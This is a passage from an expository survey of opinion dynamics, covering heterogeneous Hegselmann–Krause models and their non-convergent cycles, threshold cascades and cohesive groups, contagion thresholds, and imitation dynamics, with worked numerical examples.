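where φ, between 0 and 1, is its commitment to its own opinion. If φ = 1 and actions match opinions at the start, this is the Hegselmann–Krause rule. If φ = 0, everyone takes the same action after one round, namely the initial average. Agents whose opinions are then within ε of that action converge to it, and the others keep their opinions forever while acting against them.

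For values of φ in between, Song and colleagues prove that either all opinions and actions converge to a single value, or some agents are left with no action within reach, keep their opinions and act as unintended leaders. In the second case, everyone else's opinions and all the actions approach the range between the leaders' lowest and highest opinions, but the theorem does not guarantee that they stop moving inside that range.

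It also assumes that after some finite time the pattern of influence, including which agents are isolated, stops changing. Song and colleagues have not proved this, although it held in their simulations with ten agents. The assumption rules out a lone leader, because everyone's actions would converge to the leader's opinion and eventually come within ε of it, so the leader would no longer be isolated.

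*Game Theory Based Community-Aware Opinion Dynamics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, also 2026) models agents on a fixed social network who alternate between choosing a community and revising their opinions. Each pair of neighbours has a shared value, the sum of what both would gain from being in the same community, which is positive when their opinions are close and negative when they are far apart. An agent's payoff is the total of these values over its neighbours in its own community. The sum of the values over all neighbouring pairs that share a community is an exact potential, so a pure Nash equilibrium exists, and agents who switch communities one at a time reach one.

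Zhang and colleagues also claim that the equilibrium they reach maximises total welfare, which is not true in general. Suppose four agents are in two communities of two, with a value of 3 between the agents in each pair and 1 between agents from different pairs. Nobody wants to switch, since their payoff would fall from 3 to 2. The total value is 6, but it would be 10 if all four shared one community.

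When these agents revise their opinions, they give extra weight to members of their own community and ignore anyone whose opinion differs from theirs by more than βγᵀ, where T is the round number and β and γ are between 0 and 1. This bound shrinks towards zero, and no agent can move further than the bound in any round, so from round T onwards an agent can move at most βγᵀ/(1 − γ) in total. Opinions therefore converge on any network, but only because agents gradually stop responding to opinions that differ from their own, and neighbours in the same community may still disagree at the end.

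## Unequal confidence bounds and opinions that never settle

Some people listen to almost anyone, while others listen only to those who nearly agree with them. We can represent this difference in the Hegselmann–Krause model by giving each agent its own confidence bound.

If the bounds are equal, opinions eventually stop changing in every run with finitely many agents. If the bounds are unequal, opinions may never settle. *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge* (Etesami and Touri, October 2026) describes six agents whose opinions repeat every ten rounds. This is a counterexample to the long-held conjecture that each agent's opinion would at least approach a limit. *Cycles of Arbitrary Period in Multidimensional Heterogeneous Hegselmann–Krause Dynamics* (Proskurnikov and Zabarianska, 2026) traces the conjecture to Jan Lorenz's doctoral thesis, *Repeated Averaging and Bounded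 Confidence* (2007). Others usually cite it from *Opinion Dynamics in Heterogeneous Networks* (Mirtabatabaei and Bullo, 2011), which centres on it.

### Listening that runs one way

Su and Yu (2016), in *Partial Convergence of Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, give an example of one-sided listening with three agents at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, whose bounds are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. The middle agent hears both of the others, and they hear only themselves. It moves to about 0.433, then 0.444, and approaches 0.45 without reaching it, because its distance from 0.45 shrinks to a third in each round. The profile (0.1, 0.45, 0.8) is a fixed point in which an agent still listens to others it disagrees with, which cannot happen when finitely many agents have equal bounds.

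Agents can also overtake one another. If a fourth agent starts at 0.41 with a bound of 0.1, then in one round the open-minded agent moves from 0.4 to 0.4275 and the fourth agent moves from 0.41 to 0.405.

The proof that simulation runs stop when all bounds are equal fails when listening is one-sided. If A hears B but B does not hear A, B can move away from A without taking A into account, so the sum V need not fall. For the same reason, the road-building game of Etesami and Başar no longer has an exact potential function. Suppose A and B are 0.3 apart, A's bound is 0.1 and B's is 0.5. A small move by B changes B's payoff, but a small move by A does not change A's payoff, and no exact potential function can match both.

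### Why the conjecture looked true

Several partial results suggested that opinions converge. Lorenz (2007), in *A Stabilization Theorem for Dynamics of Continuous Opinions*, proved that a wide class of averaging models settle under conditions that include mutual confidence. Bernard Chazelle and Chu Wang proved convergence when some agents never move and all the others have the same bound, provided the distance between opinions is measured in a straight line.

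Su and Yu allowed any positive confidence bounds and proved that the lowest and highest opinions stop changing after finitely many rounds. Unless the whole group ends in consensus, every agent that is not at one of these extremes stays further from both than the smallest bound in the group. If the opinions initially span no more than twice the smallest bound, no agent can be that far from both extremes, so every opinion stops changing. But a single agent with a very small bound makes that condition almost impossible to meet.

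Mirtabatabaei and Bullo studied the pattern of who hears whom. While this pattern stays constant, opinions converge, because the rule is ordinary averaging with fixed weights and every agent gives some weight to itself. They proved that a run converges if it comes close enough to a fixed point where no two agents' opinions differ by exactly the bound of either agent. In their 2,000 simulations, with opinions drawn at random between 0 and 1 and bounds between 0 and 0.3, every run eventually met a condition of this kind. Lorenz's simulations in *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence* (2008) had suggested that mixed bounds make consensus more likely than a uniform bound with the same average.

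Mirtabatabaei and Bullo added two further conjectures: that the pattern of who hears whom always stops changing, and that each agent eventually either stands still or moves steadily towards its limit from one side. Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin (2026), in *Non-freezing of the proximity digraph and non-pseudostable convergence*, refuted both with one example. They had asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, whether the pattern must stop changing if opinions converge, and the model replied with seven agents:

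| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 18 | 42 | 48 | 12 | 48 | 42 | 18 |
| Opinion in round 0 | 0 | 38 | 69 | 84 | 99 | 130 | 168 |
| Opinion in round 1 | 0 | 35.67 | 72.5 | 84 | 95.5 | 132.33 | 168 |
| Limit | 0 | 36 | 72 | 84 | 96 | 132 | 168 |

Each round multiplies every agent's distance from its limit by −1/6, so agents 2, 3, 5 and 6 overshoot their limits every time. The limits of agents 3 and 5 are exactly 12 away from agent 4, whose bound is 12. Agent 4 therefore hears both of them in every odd round and neither in every even round. It stays at 84 because their opinions always average 84.

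Because this run still converges and depends on two agents approaching the exact edge of another agent's range, Hegarty and colleagues at first thought the conjectures might hold for almost all starting profiles. A couple of weeks later, the six-agent cycle ruled that out.

### Six agents that repeat every ten rounds

Etesami and Touri place six agents symmetrically around 1/2:

- two end agents at 0 and 1, with a bound of 0.001
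- two outer agents at about 0.139 and 0.861, with a bound of 0.25
- two inner agents at 0.4 and 0.6, with a bound of 0.59

The end agents hear only themselves and never move. The profile stays symmetric, so we only need to follow the left half. The left outer agent has opinion p and the left inner agent has opinion q, so their mirror images have opinions 1 − p and 1 − q.

The left outer agent always hears the end agent at 0. It also hears the left inner agent when q − p is at most 0.25. Its next opinion is (p + q)/3 if it hears the inner agent and p/2 otherwise.

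The left inner agent always hears the end agent at 0, the left outer agent and the other inner agent. It hears the right outer agent only when the distance between them, 1 − p − q, is at most 0.59, so p + q must be at least 0.41. If it does not hear the right outer agent, its next opinion is (1 + p)/4. If it does, it averages the five opinions 0, p, q, 1 − q and 1 − p, which add up to 2, so it moves to exactly 2/5 whatever p and q were.

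| Round | Left outer agent, p | Left inner agent, q | Inner hears right outer agent? | Outer hears left inner agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1391 | 0.4000 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0.0695 | 0.4000 | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.0348 | 0.4000 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.0174 | 0.4000 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.0087 | 0.4000 | no | no |
| 5 | 0.0043 | 0.2522 | no | yes |
| 6 | 0.0855 | 0.2511 | no | yes |
| 7 | 0.1122 | 0.2714 | no | yes |
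| 8 | 0.1279 | 0.2780 | no | yes |
| 9 | 0.1353 | 0.2820 | yes | yes |
| 10 | 0.1391 | 0.4000 | yes | no |

At first the left inner agent is outside the left outer agent's range, so the left outer agent drifts towards 0, halving its opinion each round. The right outer agent drifts towards 1 and by round 4 is outside the left inner agent's range. Having lost the highest opinion in its range, the left inner agent drops to about 0.25. This brings it within range of the left outer agent, which starts to climb. The right outer agent moves down by the same amounts, and in round 9 it is back within the left inner agent's range, so the left inner agent jumps back to 0.4. The jump takes it out of the left outer agent's range, and the cycle starts over.

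Ten rounds turn the starting value p into 2161/15552 + p/1024. The run repeats exactly if this equals p, which gives p = 34576/248589. Any p from 0.139 to 0.14 leads to the same sequence of yes and no, and every ten rounds divide its distance from the exact value by 1,024, so the cycle attracts nearby runs. Hegarty and colleagues note that the conjecture fails for an open set of starting profiles, so sufficiently small changes to any of the six opinions do not restore convergence. Mirtabatabaei and Bullo's simulations could not have drawn these six bounds, because their bounds never exceeded 0.3.

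The same six agents also have fixed points. Every consensus is still a fixed point, and still a Nash equilibrium if each agent has the road-building payoff with its own bound. The profile (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1) is another fixed point, much closer to the cycle. The agent at 0.2 averages 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the agent at 0.4 averages the lowest five opinions, and neither moves. If the outer agents start at 0.16 and 0.84 instead of 0.139 and 0.861, they hear the inner agents from the beginning, and the run converges to this profile.

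Neither a proof that a fixed point exists nor a complete list of fixed points is therefore enough to determine whether a given run will reach one. Lorenz (2008), in *Fixed points in models of continuous opinion dynamics under bounded confidence*, showed that with equal bounds the Hegselmann–Krause and Deffuant–Weisbuch rules have the same fixed points, yet starting from opinions (0, 0.2, 0.4, 1) they can lead to different numbers of clusters.

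### Which groups can cycle

Etesami and Touri had first tried to prove the conjecture, and showed that opinions on a single scale cannot alternate between two profiles. Suppose they did, and that the agent that moves furthest moves up by Δ in one round and back down in the next. Anyone it stops hearing after moving up must have been below its new opinion, since nobody moves more than Δ and so nobody it heard before can now be above its range. Likewise, anyone it starts hearing must be above its old opinion.

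Suppose both averages include only the agents it hears in both rounds, itself among them. Leaving out the low opinions it drops can only raise the first round's average, and leaving out the high ones it gains can only lower the second's. The average opinion of the remaining agents must therefore fall by at least Δ. This is impossible, because the agent itself rises by Δ and no agent falls by more than Δ.

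Proskurnikov and Zabarianska prove that with three agents or fewer, every run converges for any positive confidence bounds, any number of topics and any way of measuring distance. Either the opinions stop changing, or two agents stay fixed while the third approaches the midpoint between them, as in Su and Yu's example. With four agents there are no cycles, but the proof does not rule out a run that never settles and never repeats.

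Even when a run converges, its limit may not be a fixed point. In an example from the same paper, agents at 0.3, −1 and 1 have bounds of 2, 1 and 1/2. The agent at 0.3 hears everyone and moves to 0.1, then 0.033, approaching 0. It is always more than 1 away from the agent at −1, which therefore never hears it. But at the limit (0, −1, 1), the distance is exactly 1, and the agent at −1 would move. This can happen only because the update rule is not continuous. With three agents, the problem does not occur if they hear only opinions strictly closer than their bounds.

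### Five agents and three topics

Five agents are enough for a cycle if they hold opinions on three topics. In the example by Proskurnikov and Zabarianska, an opinion is a point with three coordinates, and the distance between two opinions is the sum of the differences on each topic. Four agents with a bound of 2 are at (0, 0, 0), (9, 0, 0), (0, 9, 0) and (0, 0, 9). They are at least 9 apart, so they do not influence one another. The fifth agent has a bound of 10.5 and starts at (1, 1, 1).

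From there, its distance to (0, 0, 0) is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and its distance to each of the other three agents is 8 + 1 + 1 = 10. It hears all four, and the five opinions add up to (10, 10, 10), so it moves to their average, (2, 2, 2). Now its distance to (0, 0, 0) is 6, but its distance to each of the other three is 7 + 2 + 2 = 11, which is more than 10.5. It hears only the agent at (0, 0, 0) and itself, so it moves back to their average, (1, 1, 1). The moving agent is never closer than 3 to any of the others, so they never hear it, and it alternates between the two points forever.

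The move to (2, 2, 2) brings the agent one unit closer to (9, 0, 0) on one topic but takes it one unit further away on each of the other two. The straight-line distance to (9, 0, 0), however, falls from about 8.1 to 7.5, so under that measure the agent would continue to hear everyone and converge to (2.25, 2.25, 2.25). Whether this group settles therefore depends on how people combine disagreements on several topics.

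Longer cycles use a larger jump followed by repeated halving. If distance is the largest difference on any topic, four suitably placed agents can send the fifth from (1, 1, 1) to (4, 4, 4), then to (2, 2, 2) and back to (1, 1, 1). Proskurnikov and Zabarianska construct cycles of every length from two upwards, for three or more topics and for a family of distance measures. Each measure raises the difference on each topic to a power p of at least 1, adds the results and takes the pth root. The construction works for every p except 2, which gives straight-line distance.

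Their mechanism cannot work with one or two topics, and it is not known whether five agents can cycle in some other way with so few topics. Six agents can cycle with any number of topics, because the opinions of Etesami and Touri's agents can lie along a line. It is also unknown whether a cycle on one topic needs three different bounds, as in the six-agent example, or only two.

### Limits on influence instead of confidence

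Mirtabatabaei and Bullo also introduced a bounded-influence model, in which agent i hears agent j if their opinions differ by no more than j's influence bound. For example, a well-known commentator might reach people with very different views, while a shy colleague might reach only those who nearly agree. If all the bounds are equal, this is the same as the original model.

In the bounded-influence model, agents who agree hear the same people, so they agree forever, whereas in the bounded-confidence model a more open-minded agent can move away from one it agrees with. Mirtabatabaei and Bullo conjectured that bounded influence makes runs more likely to stop in finite time, and in their simulations only four of 1,000 bounded-influence runs did not.

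These runs can cycle too. Searches for examples with few agents had found nothing, so *Non-convergence in heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause dynamics*, by the three researchers behind the seven-agent example, uses clusters of different sizes. Claude Opus 5.5 found the following group of 53 agents, after many failed attempts, once the researchers tried this idea:

| Cluster | Agents | Influence bound | Starting opinion |
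|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 9 | −8.1 |
| C | 32 | 5.3 | about −1.25 |
| V | 4 | 3 | about 1.32 |
| R₁ | 6 | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| R₂ | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |

L, R₁ and R₂ never move. C always hears L, and V always hears C and R₂. For about 45 rounds C also hears V, and the two drift upwards together. Then V comes close enough to R₁ to hear its six agents, which pull V up to about 3.5. V is now more than 3 away from C, so C no longer hears it and falls back towards L. V follows because it still hears C. After eight rounds V no longer hears R₁, and a round later it is close enough for C to hear it again. The opinions approach a cycle that repeats every 55 rounds.

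Small changes to all the opinions and influence bounds don't prevent the cycling, so the 53 agents could all start with different opinions and bounds. With three topics, five agents are enough for opinions to cycle. When Proskurnikov and Zabarianska give the four still agents in their three-round cycle an influence bound of 16.5 and the moving agent a bound of 0.5, the opinions follow the same path.

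In both models, it is unknown how often a random group would cycle, although the probability should be positive for any reasonable way of drawing the opinions and bounds. Every published run that fails to converge is periodic or approaches a periodic run. Nobody has shown whether opinions can also change forever without falling into a repeating pattern.

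## Thresholds, cascades and the groups that stop them

Many disagreements are between two options, such as whether to join a strike or which of two apps to use. In a threshold model, an agent switches options once a set share of its neighbours has switched. Opinions always settle if nobody ever switches back, and an exact condition determines whether a new opinion reaches everyone.

### From payoffs to a threshold

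Each agent holds opinion 0 or 1. In *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, Easley and Kleinberg (2010) derive the switching rule from a coordination game that each agent plays with each of its neighbours. Two neighbours each get a payoff of a if both hold opinion 1, b if both hold 0, and nothing if they differ, where a and b are positive. An agent must hold the same opinion towards all its neighbours.

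Suppose an agent has d neighbours and a share p of them hold 1. Choosing 1 then pays pda, and choosing 0 pays (1 − p)db. Opinion 1 is at least as good when

p ≥ b/(a + b)

The right-hand side is the agent's threshold, q. If a = 3 and b = 2, an agent switches to 1 once at least 2/5 of its neighbours hold 1. We assume that agents choose 1 in a tie.

Suppose everyone starts at 0 except a few initial adopters, who hold 1 for reasons outside the game and never give it up. In each round, everyone else whose threshold is met switches to 1. This chain of adoptions is a threshold cascade. Nobody who switches wants to switch back, for the same reason as in the finite opinion games, so with n agents the cascade stops after fewer than n rounds.

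When the cascade stops, everyone who switched has at least a share q of neighbours at 1, and everyone still at 0 has less. They are all playing best responses, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the initial adopters are committed to 1. It is also an equilibrium of the original game if each initial adopter ends up with at least a share q of neighbours at 1, since an adopter with a smaller share would do better to go back to 0.

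### A crowd of 100 people

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives each person their own threshold. In the main example, 100 people are in a square where they can all see one another. A person's threshold is the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. One person has threshold 0, one has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. These two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot.

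If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins, and the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

To find the outcome for any crowd, let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is at most r, with thresholds now also measured as shares. If a share r(t) is rioting in round t, then

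r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing at a fixed point, where F(r) = r. F can jump, but it never falls as r rises, so Tarski's theorem guarantees a fixed point. A crowd that starts with no rioters ends at the lowest one.

In the original crowd, k + 1 people have a threshold of at most k, for every k from 0 to 99. The number of rioters therefore always grows until it reaches 100, which is the only fixed point. In the altered crowd, only one person has a threshold of at most 1, so a riot of one is also a fixed point. A riot of 100 is still an equilibrium, but the riot stops growing at one person.

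Granovetter also considers a crowd of 100 whose thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation grows, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. With a standard deviation of 10, there are three fixed points, at about 1%, 14% and 100% of the crowd. The crowd stops at 1%, but if an outside event brought in 15%, everyone else would follow. As the standard deviation increases, the lower two fixed points move towards each other. At about 12.2 they merge and disappear, leaving only the high one.

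Chance alone can produce similar differences. Suppose a city's population has evenly spread thresholds, as in the original crowd, and 100 people gather at random. Granovetter calculates that with probability 0.37 the crowd contains nobody with threshold 0, so there is no riot. With probability 0.14 it contains exactly one person with threshold 0 and nobody with threshold 1, so there is one rioter. More than half of all crowds produce at most one rioter, and two cities with the same population can have very different histories of rioting.

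Friendships can also affect whether people join a riot. Suppose friends count double, and a person with a threshold of 50% sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100. If 15 of that person's 20 friends are rioting, the perceived share is 63/120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. In Granovetter's simulations, random friendships usually stopped the original crowd from rioting, and the most common result was a single rioter. The altered crowd rarely had more than five to ten rioters.

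This sensitivity partly depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the crowd. In the altered crowd, if any other person joined by mistake, there would be two rioters, and everyone else would follow.

Grabisch and Rusinowska describe a version of the threshold model with anticonformists, who hold 1 only while the share of people at 1 is below their threshold. Anyone may switch back, and thresholds are normally distributed. If conformists are in the majority, a larger share at 1 in one round leads to a larger share in the next, and the share settles. If anticonformists are in the majority, a larger share leads to a smaller one. There is exactly one fixed point in that case, but if the thresholds are bunched closely enough, the share alternates between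 two levels forever.

### The groups that stop a cascade

On a network, agents respond only to their neighbours. A set of agents is a cohesive group of density p if each member has at least a share p of its neighbours inside the set. Easley and Kleinberg, following a 2000 paper by the economist Stephen Morris, prove that if all agents have the same threshold q, a cascade reaches everyone exactly when the agents other than the initial adopters contain no cohesive group of density greater than 1 − q.

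The first member of such a group to adopt would need at least a share q of its neighbours to have adopted already, all of them outside the group. But more than a share 1 − q of its neighbours are inside, so less than a share q are outside. Therefore no member of the group ever adopts.

Conversely, suppose the cascade stops before reaching everyone. Each agent still at 0 has a share of less than q of its neighbours at 1, and so a share of more than 1 − q at 0. The agents at 0 therefore form a cohesive group of density greater than 1 − q.

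For example, take two triangles of friends joined by one link:

```
U           Z
| \       / |
|  W --- X  |
| /       \ |
V           Y
```

Let q = 2/5 and let U be the only initial adopter. V adopts in round 1, because half its neighbours have adopted. W has one adopter among its three neighbours in round 1 and two in round 2, when it adopts. Only 1/3 of X's neighbours have adopted, which is less than 2/5, so the cascade stops. X, Y and Z form a cohesive group of density 2/3, which is greater than 1 − q = 3/5.

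If a rises from 3 to 4, q falls to 1/3. X then adopts, followed by Y and Z, so a small improvement in the new option spreads it from half the network to all of it. Persuading any one of X, Y and Z would also spread it to the whole network. In a larger network, the choice of whom to persuade can matter a lot. Easley and Kleinberg give an example with 17 agents in which persuading either of two agents restarts a stalled cascade, while persuading one of their neighbours has no further effect.

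X hears about the new opinion as soon as W adopts it, but doesn't adopt it. Links between tightly knit groups spread news well but are poor at spreading behaviour that people take up only when several of their friends have. Easley and Kleinberg suggest this is one reason social movements often grow locally and slowly.

If thresholds differ, the proof still works, but the share of each member's neighbours inside the blocking group must exceed 1 minus that member's threshold. It is easy to check whether a given set of initial adopters will reach everyone by running the cascade, but *Intervention problems in the Linear Threshold Model* (2026) reports that finding the minimum-cost intervention that triggers a full cascade is NP-complete. Protecting a network against every possible small shock is also difficult, since there are more than 75 million ways to choose five initial adopters from 100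 agents. According to *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026), earlier research offers no checkable condition that is both necessary and sufficient for an arbitrary network with unequal weights to withstand all shocks of a given size.

With q = 2/5, the six-agent network has exactly four equilibria in which no agent randomises: everyone at 0, everyone at 1, and two with one triangle at 1 and the other at 0. If agents may switch back, the order of moves can decide which equilibrium they reach. Suppose only W holds 1. If W revises first, it returns to 0 and everyone stays there. If U and V revise first, they switch to 1 and the triangle stays at 1. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (2026) gives another network threshold game that has exactly four equilibria. From one starting profile in that game, everyone ends up with one option if all upward switches come first,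 and with the other if all downward switches come first.

### Infinite networks and the contagion threshold

Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, asks when an opinion can spread from a finite group to an infinite population where each agent has a limited number of neighbours. The contagion threshold of a network is the largest q at which some finite group can start such a spread. Morris lets agents return to 0, but proves that the contagion threshold is the same if they can't.

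On an endless line, where each agent has one neighbour on either side, the contagion threshold is 1/2. If q is at most 1/2, one adopting neighbour is enough to convert an agent, so two adjacent adopters convert the agents on either side of them, and the opinion keeps spreading in both directions. If q is greater than 1/2, an agent adopts only after both neighbours have, so the opinion doesn't spread.

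On an endless square grid, each agent has four neighbours and the contagion threshold is 1/4. If q is at most 1/4, one adopting neighbour is again enough. If q is greater, the opinion never crosses a vertical line drawn to the right of all the initial adopters. Every agent on or beyond the line has at least three of its four neighbours there too, so these agents form a cohesive group of density 3/4, which is greater than 1 − q.

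Adding neighbours can make contagion easier. If grid agents also listen to their four diagonal neighbours, the contagion threshold rises to 3/8, and it approaches 1/2 as the neighbourhoods get larger. In a hierarchy where everyone has m subordinates and, except at the top, one superior, the threshold is only 1/(m + 1). A person and everyone below them form a cohesive group of density m/(m + 1), because only the person at its head has a neighbour outside. When an opinion spreads quickly, the people it reaches have few neighbours in common, so they don't reinforce one another. Morris proves that the contagion threshold is close to 1/2 if the number of people within k steps of where the opinion starts grows more slowly than exponentially in k, and agents far from there all have about the same share of neighbours closer to the starting point.

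The contagion threshold is at most 1/2. Suppose q is greater than 1/2, and let H be the number of links between adopters and non-adopters. H starts finite because there are finitely many initial adopters, each with finitely many neighbours. Each new adopter has more links to adopters than to non-adopters. When it adopts, its links to adopters leave the count and its links to non-adopters enter it, so H falls by at least 1. Agents that adopt in the same round can be counted one after another. H cannot be negative, so only finitely many agents ever adopt.

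Since q is at most 1/2 only when a is at least b, an opinion can take over an infinite network from a finite start only if agreeing on it gives at least as high a payoff as agreeing on the old one. This need not hold in a finite network. In a star, where the centre is everyone else's only neighbour, a committed adopter at the centre converts everyone, however small the payoff from agreeing on the new opinion.

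Both opinions can also survive side by side. If everyone on one half of the grid holds 1 and everyone on the other half holds 0, the agents at the border have three of their four neighbours on their own side. This split is an equilibrium for every q from 1/4 to 3/4. More generally, Morris proves that if the number of people within k steps grows more slowly than exponentially, an equilibrium with both opinions exists for every q between the contagion threshold and 1 minus the contagion threshold. On the line, this result guarantees such an equilibrium only at q = 1/2.

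These results assume finitely many initial adopters. If each agent instead starts at 1 independently with some small probability, an infinite grid has infinitely many initial adopters, including fully adopted patches of every finite size. Morris cites work suggesting that the critical value of q on the grid then rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

### Large cascades on random networks

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) examines when a single adopter can set off a cascade that reaches a sizeable share of a very large network. An agent is vulnerable if one adopting neighbour is enough to make it switch, which for an agent with k neighbours means a threshold of at most 1/k. The share of agents with k neighbours is pₖ, the probability that such an agent is vulnerable is ρₖ, and the average number of neighbours is z.

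Follow a link from an adopter to one of its neighbours. Well-connected agents are at the end of more links, so the neighbour has k links with probability kpₖ/z. If it is vulnerable, it adopts and exposes k − 1 further agents. The cascade can keep growing if each exposed agent leads, on average, to more than one further exposure. Summing over all values of k, this gives Watts's cascade condition:

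sum of k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ > z

The calculation assumes a random network large enough that short loops are rare, so hardly anyone has two adopting neighbours early in the cascade.

If everyone's threshold is 0.18, agents with at most five neighbours are vulnerable. When links are placed at random, the condition then holds if the average number of neighbours is between about 1.0 and 5.8. In Watts's simulations of 10,000 agents with one initial adopter, large cascades occurred over a similar range. Below this range the network is too fragmented for a cascade to travel far, and above it most agents have too many neighbours for one adopter to sway them.

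Near the lower end of the range, cascades come in all sizes, and the best-connected agents are much more likely than others to start large ones. Near the upper end, almost every cascade dies out at once, but very rarely one spreads to nearly the whole network. In simulations with 1,000 agents and an average of 6.14 neighbours each, one trial in 1,000 produced a large cascade, and the network would have seemed stable in the other 999.

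Within the range, the frequency of large cascades closely matched the share of agents in or next to the largest connected group of vulnerable agents. Once a large cascade started, it usually spread far beyond the vulnerable agents, because other agents then had several neighbours who had adopted.

Variation in thresholds widens the range in which large cascades occur, since some agents with low thresholds are also well connected. The range is narrower when agents differ in how many neighbours they have, because those who are vulnerable only through having few neighbours can pass an opinion to few others.

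### Network clustering and opinion clusters

Network clustering is the tendency of an agent's neighbours to be neighbours of one another. It is a property of the network, whereas opinion clusters are a property of the opinion profile. In the six-agent example, network clustering makes each triangle cohesive, which stops the cascade at W and leaves two opinion clusters. Each cluster is stable because its members mostly listen to one another.

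Cohesive groups don't require network clustering, though. The square grid has no triangles at all, but half of it can keep its own opinion.

Network clustering can also help a cascade. Suppose agents on a ring are linked to the two nearest agents on each side, q is 1/2, and two adjacent agents adopt. The next agent has two adopters among its four neighbours, so it adopts too, and the opinion spreads around the whole ring. If the links were random, nearly everyone next to the initial pair would have only one adopting neighbour out of four, and the cascade would usually stop at once.

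Watts's condition does not account for this reinforcement. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) notes that the condition may change if the network is clustered or if linked agents' numbers of neighbours are correlated. *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) simulates a company giving a new app feature to a random share of users. Other users adopt the feature once enough of their friends have. Above a critical share, the feature spreads to the whole network. On clustered networks this critical share is lower and the transition is less abrupt, because a few users in the same neighbourhood can push each other's friends over the threshold.

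Opinion clusters can form even when nobody prefers either option. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz, 2026) studies agents who only want to match their neighbours and can send messages up to r steps away. On a line, they can split into communities of 2r + 1 agents, each with a leader in the middle who tosses a coin and tells the others what to choose. Only one link in every 2r + 1 joins two communities, and the two agents it connects disagree half the time. With r = 10, about 2.4% of neighbouring pairs disagree.

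Such small losses are possible only if the network can be divided into communities of limited size with few links between them. Many models of social networks, including typical random networks, can't be divided this way. Hutchcroft and colleagues prove that on such networks a fixed share of neighbouring pairs must disagree as long as agents have no initial bias towards either option. This holds whether or not the agents' choices form an equilibrium.

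### Copying better-paid neighbours

Agents in a threshold model work out which opinion has the higher payoff, but people may instead copy whoever seems to be doing well. *Consensus and Information Cascades in Game-Theoretic Imitation Dynamics* (Griffin, Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2019) models this kind of copying. Each agent plays a game with all its neighbours, choosing each option with some probability. In every round, it moves its probabilities part of the way towards a weighted average of those of its neighbours with higher payoffs than its own, with more weight on those whose payoffs are higher. An agent with no such neighbour keeps its probabilities unchanged.

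Griffin and colleagues prove that the agents reach consensus if, after some round, the pattern of who imitates whom stops changing and exactly one agent has nobody to imitate. That agent stays where it is, those who imitate only it converge to it, and the others follow in turn. It is not known whether the rule always converges, but Griffin and colleagues conjecture that it does if agents move in small enough steps.

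A consensus reached this way need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always earns more by defecting, although two players who both cooperate do better than two who both defect. Suppose three agents who are all neighbours cooperate with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The agent at 0.3 earns the most, so the other two converge to 0.3. This is a fixed point because all three now earn the same and have nobody to imitate. But each agent could earn more by never cooperating, and the game's only Nash equilibrium is for all three to do so.

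When the prisoner's dilemma players can also drop links that don't benefit them and add links that benefit both sides, any network that stops changing consists of separate groups. Within each group, everyone is linked to everyone else and plays the same strategy. These groups have density 1, so no outside opinion can enter.

Griffin and colleagues also simulated a coordination game on the real friendship network of 34 karate club members. In two runs, the two best-connected members started with the same strategy and everyone else started with a random one. One run ended in consensus, while the other settled with members playing different strategies.

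### Thresholds measured in people

Most models assume the thresholds. Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, measured them in a paid experiment with 399 people. Participants could take 100 points for certain or adopt a "product", an urn that paid 300 points if a ball drawn from it was blue and nothing otherwise. For each product, they said whether they would adopt if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers did. In 92.9% of cases the answers fit a threshold, meaning that a participant who would adopt with a given number of adopting peers would also adopt with any higher number.

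Thresholds varied widely between people and depended on the product. When all the balls were visible, the average threshold among those willing to adopt was 0.30 peers for an urn with 90% blue balls and 1.83 for an urn with 50%. Hiding half the balls raised the average for the more attractive urn to 1.59.

Lazzaro and colleagues gave these thresholds to simulated agents on a ring like the one above and gradually replaced local links with long-distance ones, which reduces clustering. For the attractive products, the long links increased adoption because enough agents had low thresholds to carry the product into new parts of the ring. For the unattractive products, and for one whose balls were all hidden, adoption barely spread with or without long links. Long links did not reduce adoption of any product, although they would on this ring if every agent had a threshold of 1/2.

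The participants' payoffs did not depend on their peers' choices, so these thresholds do not come from a coordination game. Peers' choices mattered only as evidence about the hidden balls, since peers might have different information. A cascade among such people still stops, but not necessarily at a Nash equilibrium, because the participants may misread the evidence.

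## Learning from what others choose

Participants in Lazzaro and colleagues' study treated their peers' choices as evidence, and economists have built a family of models on this idea. In these models, each agent wants only to be right about some fact and has private evidence about it, called a signal. Agents see what others choose but not their signals.

### How two choices start a cascade

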